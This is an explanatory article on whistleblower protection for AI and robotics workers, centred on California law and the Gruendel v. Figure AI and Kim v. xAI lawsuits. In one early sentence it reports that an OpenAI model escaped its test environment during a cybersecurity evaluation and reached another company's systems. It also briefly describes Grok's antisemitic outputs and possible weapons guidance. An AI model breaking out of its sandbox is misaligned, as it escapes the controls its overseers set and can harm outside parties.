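# Whistleblower protection for employees who report safety concerns in AI and robotics firms

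## Why the law protects employees who report danger

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation, usually one they work for, to someone able to act on it. Whistleblower laws forbid the employer to punish that person for the report. Lawyers call the report a protected disclosure and the punishment retaliation, which includes dismissal, demotion, harassment and other harm at work. In the United States, many of these laws were developed to address government waste, unsafe workplaces and financial fraud. Two lawsuits under Californian law, one against the robot maker Figure AI and one against the AI developer xAI, have raised whistleblower claims in newer industries.

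### What outsiders cannot see

An AI company may work with a new model for months before anyone outside can try it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing GPT-4, according to the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some models may never reach the public. Of the 20 researchers who gave the interviewers a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release.

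*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why AI models used only inside a company are hard to oversee. These models don't get the customer complaints, outside research and press coverage that a released product does, although they may run with fewer safeguards than the public version and have access to the company's own code. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site, and drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before testing begins. AI developers face much lighter duties, so officials learn mostly what the companies choose to tell them.

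Danger can arise at this stage too. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Robots pose a more familiar hazard. Many robot accidents happen during programming, testing, setup or maintenance, when a worker may be standing within the machine's reach, according to *Robotics*, a guidance page from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Staff who work around a prototype are therefore exposed to its faults long before customers are.

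Companies have kept knowledge of danger to themselves before. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), tobacco firms' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the firms publicly stressed doubt, and ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative.

The best figures on how much insiders contribute when they speak up come from fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the detection of 43% of the frauds, as Accounting Today's *Organizations lose 5% to fraud each year* reported, and employees supplied 55% of the tips. The study includes only detected frauds, and a false invoice is easier to recognise than a new kind of technical risk. Still, it is some evidence that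 employees often bring problems to light, even in firms that already have accountants and auditors.

### Whistleblowing, leaking, dissent and resignation

Suppose an engineer at a company building robots for care homes finds that a lifting arm sometimes fails to stop when a patient grips it. She is whistleblowing when she reports the fault to the head of safety and, if nothing happens, to a government safety agency.

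If she sends the test videos to a journalist without permission, she is leaking, though her motive may be just as good as a whistleblower's. People often use "leaking" and "whistleblowing" interchangeably, but their legal status differs. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes federal laws that generally protect disclosures to specified authorities, which do not usually include newspapers.

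Ordinary disagreement is also different, because it reports neither a danger nor a breach of any rule. For example, the engineer might argue for a quieter motor in a design meeting, lose the argument and keep complaining about it. In practice, the distinction can be hard to draw, especially for people whose job is to look for danger. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, warn that an employer may answer a safety researcher's claim by arguing that she was merely doing her job when she raised the concern. They want statutes to protect this "duty speech" explicitly.

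The engineer may instead resign in protest and announce that she has lost faith in management, without describing the faulty arm to anyone who could have it repaired. Her resignation may embarrass the company, but it passes on no information about the defect, and she has little to sue over under a law against retaliation if the company did nothing to push her out. One person can do several of these things in turn, and a court then has to separate the protected act from the rest.

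### At-will employment and its exceptions

Engineers who report danger need a special law because American employment is ordinarily at will. Either side may end the job at any time, without notice and for any reason the law does not forbid. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026), a note in *The Georgetown Law Journal*, explains that forty-nine states follow this rule and that Montana departed from it by statute in 1987. Without exceptions, the rule would let a company dismiss an engineer for warning it about a defect.

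The case for whistleblower law rests mainly on the interests of people outside the bargain between employer and employee. A patient whom a robot may injure, for example, is worse off if the only witness has good reason to keep quiet. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research organisation LawAI, similarly argues that the public's interest in enforcing the law justifies some interference with freedom of contract. Defenders of at-will employment argue that it gives both sides the same flexibility, since the employee may quit as freely as the employer may dismiss. Ali replies that this symmetry does not make the arrangement fair, because many Americans live from one pay cheque to the next and cannot afford to lose a job. That reply is weaker for a well-paid AI researcher with other offers, but the case for whistleblower law does not really depend on it.

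Whistleblower protection also interferes fairly little with companies. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) observe that such a law need not require a company to run any test or delay any product. The company only has to refrain from punishing people who lawfully report.

Legislatures and courts have limited the at-will rule. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred employers from dismissing people because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and later statutes added age, disability and whistleblowing. Courts developed a claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, which lawyers usually trace to a 1959 California case. The Teamsters union had fired an employee for refusing its order to make false statements to a committee of the state legislature. The court held that the union could not lawfully dismiss him for refusing, because lying to the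 legislature was a crime.

### The five questions in every whistleblower law

Whistleblower statutes differ widely, but five questions are enough to compare them: whom does the statute protect, what subjects can a report cover, who can receive it, what proof is required, and what remedy is available? An employee may need a favourable answer to all five.

A whistleblower's case can fail at once if the law doesn't cover that worker. Many state statutes cover only public employees, and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, but private companies build most of the large AI models. Protection for contractors is also uncertain, because many laws cover only employees. AI developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

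Most states protect only people who report conduct that is illegal or that they reasonably believe is illegal. A few states also protect reports of danger. New York covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and Maine covers good-faith reports of any condition or practice that would put someone's health or safety at risk. Ali places Colorado near this group but cautions that its statute may cover only workplace dangers. LawAI adds Illinois to the group.

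Employees can lose protection for an otherwise good report if they take it to the wrong recipient first. Some states require them to go to a supervisor first so that the company can correct the problem, while others require them to report to the government first. Someone without a lawyer can easily get the order wrong.

Retaliation is hard to prove because employers seldom admit to it and instead cite reasons such as poor performance or a reorganisation. Ganz and Koch recommend a two-step test. The employee must first show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A statute that requires the employee to prove more at the first step will protect fewer people.

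An employee who wins a case may recover lost wages, compensation for other harm, or the job itself. These remedies at best restore what the employee lost, but some federal programmes also pay for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can reward a person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Bullock and Arnold put its awards since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion.

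### A patchwork, and the importance of a rule to break

No single federal law protects private employees in general. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, such as one for railway workers and another for people who make and transport food. *Termination Exceptions to Employment at Will*, a guide to workers' rights from the Washington Lawyers' Committee, refers to a list of more than 120 federal laws. Under 22 of them, the employee must complain to OSHA within 30 to 180 days, depending on the law. An engineer who spends two months working out which statute applies may miss the deadline.

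State law fills some of the gaps, but unevenly. Ali compares a case from Georgia with one from Ohio. Catherine Coward, a psychiatric nurse in Georgia, told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made a patient's suicide attempt possible, and the hospital fired her. Her claim under the state's whistleblower statute failed because no Georgia law forbade the understaffing. Georgia also does not recognise the public-policy claim. In Ohio, two dental workers reported a dentist for coming to work hungover and injuring a patient. They lost under Ohio's whistleblower statute, which required a criminal offence, but the courts allowed their public-policy claim to proceed.

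California, by contrast, sets nurse-to-patient ratios by regulation, so a nurse there who complained that a ward was staffed below the legal ratio would be reporting a violation of law. Even if she gave the same warning as Coward, word for word, about the same danger to patients, her legal position would be different because her employer had broken a binding safety rule.

A public-policy claim can fail even when the rule is clear. Todd Jarrell, a cable technician in West Virginia, reported that co-workers were sabotaging communication lines to earn overtime repairing them. State law made the sabotage a crime, and Jarrell alleged that someone had died in a medical emergency while lines were down. His employer fired him within a year. In 2023 the state's highest court sided with the company, reasoning that the statute dealt with property and did not state a public policy clearly enough to put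 employers on notice. Notice matters because a company should be able to tell in advance which dismissals are unlawful, and this is the best argument for tying protection to violations of law. But the court applied the notice requirement so strictly that a man who had reported a crime was left without a remedy.

The link to illegality matters a great deal in AI and robotics because many safety standards in these fields are voluntary. The Georgia court treated staffing as a matter of "internal policy", and much of AI safety has had the same legal standing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a developer may break no law by releasing a model without following its own published safety procedure. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that releases a new model even though tests show it can carry out devastating cyberattacks and staff think its safeguards are easy to defeat.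 After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that applies, but an employee deciding beforehand whether to report would have little law to rely on.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet regulated. California has since passed SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most powerful AI models, which turns some safety commitments into legal duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an employee can therefore report a breach of those duties as a violation of law.

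OSHA has no standard specific to robotics, but its general rules on machine guarding and on cutting off hazardous energy during maintenance apply to workplace robots. An employee who reports an unguarded robot on a factory floor can therefore cite a rule, while someone who believes that a walking prototype is not yet safe to sell to families may have more trouble finding a rule that applies.

### The contracts that may stand in the way

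Private agreements also affect whether people report. Four kinds recur in disputes between technology companies and their staff:

- A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone to reveal specified information, such as trade secrets or test results.
- A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, whether or not the criticism reveals a secret.
- A separation agreement sets the terms on which an employee leaves, often with a payment in exchange for a promise not to sue or not to speak.
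- A confidential settlement ends a legal claim, usually for money, and keeps its terms or the underlying facts secret.

Employers have legitimate uses for NDAs and similar restrictions, and companies would have less reason to invest in research if they could not protect their trade secrets. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but the employee has to decide whether to report before any court has ruled. GAO notes that potential whistleblowers may not understand the laws that protect them and may stay silent for fear of the consequences.

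## Two California lawsuits: Figure AI and xAI

In September 2025, two California companies fired engineers who had spent months asking for more work on safety. Robert Gruendel worked on humanoid robots at Figure AI, and Devin Kim worked on the chatbot Grok at xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Each man later sued, alleging that his employer had fired him because of his warnings.

Most of what the public knows about the two disputes comes from the complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit and give the plaintiff's version of events. Figure denies Gruendel's version, and xAI made no immediate public reply to Kim's. Neither court appears to have ruled on the claims as of early December 2026.

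### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Figure develops general-purpose humanoid robots for factories and warehouses and wants to put them in private homes. Investors valued the company at $39 billion in 2025. According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), an article about the lawsuit, Gruendel had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety when he officially became Figure's principal robotic safety engineer on 7 October 2024. He sued Figure in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) confirms the date.

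Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* gives the fullest account of these allegations. Management listened at first, and Brett Adcock, the founder and chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved a safety roadmap. But they also told Gruendel they disliked written product requirements, and he replied that this was abnormal in machinery safety and worried him.

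At the start of 2025, Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Factories can fence off robots and train the staff who work near them, which is hardly practical in a home. Gruendel worried about the robot's strength and the unpredictable AI that controlled it. He wrote a second roadmap and held a meeting about it, which Adcock did not attend. He then sent Adcock a shorter version and, he alleges, got no answer. A vice president allegedly told him that staff would ignore his safety requirements because the chief executive "would shoot us if we did it". Gruendel's safety meetings with Adcock also went from weekly to quarterly in stages, according to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could Crush Human Skull*.

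Some of Gruendel's allegations concern investors. Figure asked him to prepare a safety plan for a presentation to two prospective investors, and he warned executives not to downgrade it afterwards, according to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. Gruendel alleges that the plan contributed to the investors' decision and that Edelberg "gutted" it the same month the investment round closed. He told the company's leaders that the change "could be interpreted as fraudulent". This warning may matter in court even though Gruendel is not suing for fraud. Misleading investors can be illegal even if no law limits how hard a robot may hit, so he can say he reported a suspected breach of law as well as a danger.

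In July 2025, Gruendel tested how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could strike. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and hit with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He also calculated that the force was more than twice what would fracture an adult's skull. Figure's experts could challenge that estimate, because the injury from a blow depends on where and how it lands. The tests measured what the robot could do to a person, but not how often it would do it.

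Gruendel cites two near misses as evidence for that second point. In one, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing beside it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. In the other, a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. Gruendel feared there were more such incidents that nobody was counting. He had set up an anonymous survey for staff to report injuries and near misses, but Landymore adds that some employees took their worries directly to Gruendel instead.

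After the impact tests, Gruendel wrote to Adcock on Slack that the robot could inflict "severe permanent injury on humans". He alleges that Adcock did not reply. He then told Edelberg that Figure needed to act immediately to keep staff away from the robots. He also pressed for a certified emergency stop. Figure allegedly cooperated for a while and then dropped the certification. In August, Gruendel found that the company had removed another safety feature, allegedly because Edelberg did not like how it looked.

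Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, citing, he alleges, a "change in business direction". His review on 29 July had praised his "continued growth and impact", according to Mike Kalil. Gizmodo reports that the praise came the day after the impact tests, along with a raise of $10,000 a year, and that the executive who gave him the news later fired him.

Figure gave a different reason publicly. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" his allegations in court. This is hard to reconcile with his July review, and Gruendel's lawyers will probably say that the company changed its story. But both reasons could be true. A manager may soften a dismissal by blaming a change of plan, and the July review does not cover Gruendel's work in August. Figure may also point to a LinkedIn post of 30 June 2025 in which Gruendel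 praised the company's "safety-forward approach". That post was about the robot's battery, and he wrote it before the July impact tests, so it does little to contradict his later warnings about the robot's strength.

Gruendel sued in federal court, but his claims rest on California law. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a French law firm's note on the case, lists three claims: retaliation under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which protects reports of suspected violations of law; retaliation under section 98.6, which protects complaints about working conditions; and wrongful termination in violation of public policy. He is seeking lost wages and benefits, damages for harm to his reputation and career, statutory penalties, punitive damages and legal fees, and has asked for a jury trial.

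### Kim v. X.AI Corp. and SpaceX

Kim sued on 9 June 2026 in the Superior Court for Santa Clara County (case no. 26CV495445). His account comes from the *Complaint* (2026) filed by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. He had worked at Amazon and the data company Scale AI before joining xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. Before accepting the job, he asked to speak to Guodong Zhang, a co-founder, and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, about how xAI handled risk. He then built the platform that the company used to collect training data and evaluate its models. In December 2024, xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to another co-founder, Jimmy Ba.

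Kim alleges that he started complaining that same month. After xAI released an image generator for Grok, he told Hendrycks and Ba that the company was putting too few people and resources into safety. In January 2025, he warned both men that Grok might give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July, he raised the danger again with Keiran Paster, who led a research team. This time he proposed specific remedies, including stronger tests of biological risk and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions.

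According to the complaint, Ba answered such warnings by saying that "AI safety is useless". In late 2024, he had allegedly said that AI would kill everyone anyway and that he wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. Kim alleges that Musk, by contrast, expected the company to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored these instructions.

Kim's other main warning was about bias. In June 2025, he and Hendrycks began studying whether Grok showed political bias or treated racial groups differently, and Kim told Ba that it was biased. On 8 July, Grok began praising Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim blames clumsy instructions that xAI had given Grok to counter a supposed bias, and says the company should have corrected the model's training instead. xAI apologised at the time and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users, according to Financial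 Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. A jury could decide why Ba fired Kim without deciding what went wrong with Grok, but the episode makes Kim's concern about the model harder to dismiss.

Kim then moved to the safety team full-time. In August, he sent a written report on discrimination by Grok to xAI's legal department, and Ba received a copy. Kim also presented his findings to the head of legal and later to Musk. He alleges that the latest model "systematically discriminated against certain racial groups", but the complaint contains no measurements and does not identify the groups. If the report still exists, it should show how strong his evidence was.

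Kim also alleges that in or around August 2025, Ba misrepresented aspects of a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid tests that European Union rules required, and that Musk had to intervene. This may be the complaint's plainest accusation of lawbreaking. But Kim does not say there that he reported the matter to anyone, and a law against retaliation protects an employee for what he reported or, in some cases, for what the employer feared he would report. As it stands, the episode mainly supports Kim's portrayal of Ba as someone who resented safety rules.

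On Friday 12 September, Kim briefed Musk on the project. He and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work to xAI's leaders the following week. On the evening of Monday 15 September, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and said they should part ways. Kim called Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for the dismissal. Ba had Kim end the call and confirmed that he was fired. That night, Kim messaged Musk to ask for his job back, and he alleges that Musk never answered.

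The complaint contains a small but important inconsistency about the meeting. According to its opening pages, Ba made and withdrew "a series of false accusations" during the meeting. According to the detailed narrative, he gave Kim only one reason there, and the changing reasons came up in a later conversation between Ba and Hendrycks, which Kim knows about only because Hendrycks told him. If the case goes to trial, Hendrycks will therefore be a crucial witness, both to the end of Kim's employment and to many of the warnings before it.

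Kim's complaint has five counts: retaliation under section 1102.5, retaliation under section 98.6, wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, unfair competition, and breach of the implied contractual duty of good faith. In the last count, he alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting, a financial motive in addition to the retaliatory one. This allegation could help Kim recover the shares, but it also lets the defence argue that safety had less to do with the dismissal than he claims.

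Kim argues that his warnings concerned violations of law, citing a federal statute on weapons information, a California provision on AI and discrimination, and consumer laws against misrepresenting a product. He alleges that he told xAI its neglect of safety would lead it to break the law. The complaint does not quote him naming any of these laws to his managers. He seeks compensation, punitive damages, legal fees and a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully.

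SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, is a defendant because it acquired xAI in February 2026 and, according to Kim, took on its liabilities. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned public share sale, which was expected to raise about $75 billion, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). The timing is not evidence of why Ba fired Kim nine months earlier, though it may have put pressure on SpaceX.

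Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Companies often don't respond on the day a lawsuit is filed, and this is not an admission. Ba had left xAI in February 2026 for the University of Toronto. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, shortly before he sued.

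### What a complaint can establish

A complaint is not evidence. The plaintiff chooses which messages to quote, and the defendant's lawyers have not yet questioned him.

The defendant can admit or deny each allegation, or ask the judge to dismiss the case early because the alleged facts, even if true, would not amount to a legal claim. If the judge refuses to dismiss it, the plaintiff has shown only that the claim is worth examining. As the case continues, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

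xAI has itself lost a case at that first stage, in the same federal court where Gruendel sued. It had accused its rival OpenAI of encouraging xAI employees to steal confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for the second time on 15 June 2026 and did not let xAI amend it again, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI's theory was that OpenAI knew a former xAI engineer was revealing trade secrets in a recruitment presentation. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) explains that each step in this theory had an innocent explanation and that xAI had alleged no facts to rule it out.

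That was a trade-secrets case, and Kim's judge will apply California's own rules of procedure. But plaintiffs in employment cases also have to deal with innocent explanations. In Gruendel's case the obvious one is poor performance, and his July raise and review are his best facts against it. Kim can point to his promotion in December 2024, but his complaint mentions no performance review from his last months at xAI. He relies more on the timing, Hendrycks's objection and Ba's alleged changes of story.

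Some of the allegations should be easy to check, such as whether Gruendel sent the Slack message to Adcock and whether Kim sent his report to the legal department. The companies presumably hold copies of such documents, so it would be foolish for a plaintiff to invent them, and this is a reason to give the specific allegations some weight even now. Spoken remarks, such as Ba's alleged comments about safety, are harder to prove, and a genuine message can still mislead when someone quotes it without the replies.

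Proving the danger would not settle either lawsuit. A jury could accept everything Gruendel says about the robot's strength and still find that Figure fired him for bad work, so a victory for Figure would not show that its robots were safe. The jury could also find that he overstated the danger but that Figure punished him for an honest and reasonable warning.

Mike Kalil noted in November 2025 that Figure had not filed a response to the suit. Since then, no ruling, arbitration order, settlement or trial date in either case seems to have become public. Either dispute could still end in private arbitration or a confidential settlement, in which case the public might never learn which account was accurate.

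### A dangerous machine and a model open to misuse

Gruendel mainly warned that the robots could physically injure people at work. An engineer can measure the force of a robot's blow and compare it with what a human body can withstand. The people at risk were easy to identify because they were standing near the prototypes, and a malfunction alone could hurt them. This warning fits fairly well under existing workplace rules on machinery.

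His warnings about using the robots in homes are harder to tie to a specific law, because those rules do not protect future customers. But even if a court finds that no law governed that use, he can still base his claim on the danger to his colleagues.

Kim has no such fallback, because he does not claim that Grok endangered anyone in xAI's offices. His warning about weapons concerned harm that would occur only if a user asked for dangerous instructions, received useful ones and acted on them. The complaint does not allege that anyone had done so. There is also no agreed measure of this risk comparable to the threshold of pain. A test can show that a model answers a dangerous question, but it is much harder to tell how much the answer would help someone build a weapon.

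xAI could argue that this chain of events is too speculative to count as a violation of law. The best reply is that the possible harm is far greater than anything a single robot could do, and that a warning is most useful before the first attack. That is a good argument for protecting people like Kim, but it does not by itself show that the present law does so. His complaint about bias may be easier to support with evidence, because xAI could repeat his tests and see whether Grok treated racial groups differently. The company might still deny that biased answers from a chatbot break any law.

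The two men's positions are otherwise similar. Both are known to have raised their concerns inside the company, and their warnings reached people who allegedly decided to fire them or worked closely with those who did. Safety was also part of both men's jobs, from the start for Gruendel and full-time from July 2025 for Kim. Their employers could therefore argue, as Ganz and Koch warn, that they were merely doing their jobs. Both lost their jobs before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so they have to rely on California's older, more general laws.

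## Which safety reports California's general law protects

The most important of those older laws is *Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024), which applies in every industry. Subdivision (b) protects an employee who discloses information if she has reasonable cause to believe it shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal rule or regulation. Subdivision (c) protects an employee who refuses to take part in such a violation. Someone who warns about a dangerous robot or AI model therefore has to connect the danger to a law.

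The section covered only reports to the government when the legislature passed it in 1984. The legislature added refusals in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and reports inside private companies in 2013, according to *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (Liu, 2023), a decision of the California Supreme Court. Gruendel and Kim took their concerns to managers, so they depend on the 2013 change.

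### Who counts as an employee

According to CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from a California state university, the Labor Code defines an employee as any person employed by a public or private employer. This nearly circular definition doesn't settle whether contractors are covered. LawAI treats them as outside the section, but adds that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee.

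California's Labor Code generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that she works free of its control and outside its usual business. Someone who spends a year testing one developer's models in that developer's offices would have a good argument that she is an employee. A consultant who evaluates models for several developers through her own firm would have a much weaker one.

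Workers from staffing agencies are employees of the agency, but section 1102.5 treats some of the companies that use them as employers too. It also forbids an employer to punish an employee because a member of her family blew the whistle. That could matter in the Bay Area, where, as LawAI notes, both partners in a couple often work in AI.

### Telling people what they already know

Some California courts used to read "disclosing" in section 1102.5 in its usual everyday sense of revealing something to a person who did not know it. Under that reading, an employee who confronted the person responsible for a violation had disclosed nothing, because that person already knew about it.

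In the *Kolla's* case, a bartender told the owner of a nightclub that he had not paid her for her last three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. An appeal court held that section 1102.5 did not protect her complaint because the owner already knew he had not paid her. The state's Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an employee can "disclose" a violation the employer already knows about. Justice Liu noted that Californians selling a house must likewise "disclose" features any buyer can see, such as a patio or a gazebo.

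He also reasoned that, under the narrower reading, an employee who knew that a colleague had already complained would lose protection for supporting the complaint, and employers and agencies would miss the corroboration. The person who broke the law may also be the one best able to correct the violation.

The ruling helps people who work closely with a company's founders. Gruendel warned Figure's leaders about changes to a safety plan that he says their chief engineer had gutted. Kim took many of his warnings to Ba, who had allegedly rejected safety measures himself. Neither company can now defeat a claim merely by showing that its executives already knew about the problems reported.

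Section 1102.5 applies whether or not reporting the information is part of the employee's duties, so an employer cannot easily argue that a safety engineer was only doing her job. The court rejected that argument in *Han v. Pfizer*, where a compliance analyst sued after reporting suspected illegal activity, according to the law firm Proskauer. The danger that Ganz and Koch describe is therefore greater in states whose statutes lack this wording about job duties.

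An employee may have a claim before she reports anything, because subdivision (b) also bars an employer from punishing her because it believes she may disclose something. Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, rely partly on this wording. Kim had planned a demonstration for xAI's leaders in the week Ba fired him.

### Reasonable cause to believe

The employee doesn't have to be right. She must believe that her information shows a violation, and the belief must be objectively reasonable.

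An employee can be wrong about the law and still be protected. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes the case of an employee who misunderstood California's Equal Pay Act, which covers only pay differences based on gender, race or ethnicity. The jury found for the employee, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, ruling that the misunderstanding could not support the claim. The appeal court reversed the judge's decision because section 1102.5 protects a reasonable belief even when it is mistaken. This helps engineers, who seldom know the details of the statutes that apply to their products.

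An employee also doesn't have to name a statute when reporting a concern. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a prosecutor told his superiors that a murder case should not go ahead. An appeal court let his whistleblower claim continue even though he had never said explicitly that the county was breaking a particular law. That decision should help Kim, whose complaint does not quote him citing any law to his managers. But in court he has to identify the laws and show why he thought xAI was breaking them.

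California's general law does not protect a report based on suspicion alone. In *Armstrong v. City of Oakland* (2025), Oakland's former police chief claimed that the federal monitor overseeing his department had issued false reports to keep collecting public money. The judge tentatively ruled that the chief had only speculated about the monitor's motives, and allowed one last attempt to supply the necessary facts. An engineer who has test results to support a safety report starts from a better position than the chief did.

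The lawyer arguing for the narrower reading in *Kolla's* warned that a broad one would turn everyday workplace disputes into whistleblower cases. Justice Liu replied that the reasonable-belief requirement excludes mere disagreements over "discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics" and similar matters. That exclusion could weaken AI safety researchers' claims. Kim's first complaint was about staffing and resources, and deciding how many people to hire looks very much like a policy choice. His later report that Grok discriminated between racial groups is more specific.

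### Refusing to take part

Subdivision (c) protects an engineer who refuses a manager's order to certify that an emergency stop passed a test it failed, if signing would break a safety regulation.

But subdivision (c) omits the words about reasonable cause. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), an appeal court concluded that the refused activity must be one that would actually result in a violation. An engineer who refuses because of an understandable mistake about the regulation could therefore lose, although subdivision (b) would have protected her if she had reported the same belief. She would be wise to tell her manager in writing why she thinks signing would be illegal, because that explanation may itself be a protected disclosure.

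### Serious danger that breaks no law

Section 1102.5 does not protect an engineer who writes, "This is legal, but it will kill someone," even though her warning may be very useful to her company. She would be better off if she had reasonably but wrongly believed that the danger was illegal.

New York has largely closed this gap. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects an employee who reports a suspected violation of law or a practice that she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). It also protects her if she objects to the practice or refuses to take part in it. Former employees and many independent contractors have the same rights.

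New York's law used to be narrower than California's in one important respect. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the earlier wording, which protected a report only if the employer had broken a law and the violation had created a danger, except in cases of health-care fraud. Since 2022, either a violation or a danger has been enough.

Employers can fairly object that "danger" is vaguer than "violation". Cars and ladders are dangerous, and a company cannot look up how much danger is substantial in a statute. The word "specific" should exclude general unease about where AI is heading. New York also usually requires an employee to alert a supervisor before going to a public body, and its courts can make her pay the employer's legal fees if her suit had no basis in law or fact. Employers can also dispute whether her belief was reasonable, as the defendant did in *Cueto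 v. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), a New York case. These safeguards seem a reasonable trade-off for protecting warnings about dangers that lawmakers have not yet considered.

California now protects some reports of danger without a violation, but only for certain employees and for the catastrophic risks defined in SB 53.

### Unsafe work and the public-policy claim

Other California laws fill part of the gap. Section 6310 of the Labor Code protects employees who complain in good faith about unsafe working conditions, whether to their employer or to a safety agency. In *Hentzel v. Singer Co.* (1982), a case about an employee who had protested against tobacco smoke at work, an appeal court said this protection applies even if the employer has not breached an existing safety standard. That makes section 6310 considerably more useful than section 1102.5 to someone working beside a new kind of robot,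 which existing standards may not cover.

Employees often use the two sections together. One employee sued Pacific Bell under both and added a public-policy claim, and the court refused to decide the case without a trial (Sonoma County Superior Court, 2026). Valiant Law's *Short v. Neuralink* (2024), a complaint against Elon Musk's brain-implant company, also includes a claim under section 6310. Gruendel's reported claims do not include one, although his warnings about his colleagues' safety seem to fit that section.

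Gruendel and Kim both rely instead on section 98.6, which also forbids retaliation for conduct that section 1102.5 protects. Justice Liu thought the legislature had created this overlap deliberately, to give workers stronger protection. DDG notes that section 98.6 also gives employees a presumption of retaliation if the employer acts against them within 90 days of the protected conduct.

An employee who brings a public-policy claim must point to a policy in a constitution, a statute or a regulation that carries out a statute. The policy must benefit the public generally and must have been fundamental and well established when she lost her job.

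*Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998) shows how a public-policy claim can protect a warning about a product. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts and told his managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. He later lost his job. Section 1102.5 did not help him because it then covered only reports to the government. The California Supreme Court still allowed his public-policy claim, because federal aviation regulations existed to protect the travelling public from defective parts.

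Green was in much the same position as an engineer who warns that a robot is unsafe for customers, except that Green could rely on detailed, binding aviation rules.

### A robot at work and the same robot at home

Gruendel's warnings about danger to Figure's staff fit the law fairly well. According to DigiconAsia, his claim under section 1102.5 concerns suspected breaches of federal workplace-safety rules. Federal law has specific rules on guarding machines and cutting off hazardous energy, and it also places a general duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

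California runs its own workplace-safety programme and requires employers to have a written plan for finding and correcting hazards and investigating injuries. If Figure had no formal safety procedures when Gruendel arrived, as he alleges, he may have had a violation to report long before he measured the force of a robot's punch.

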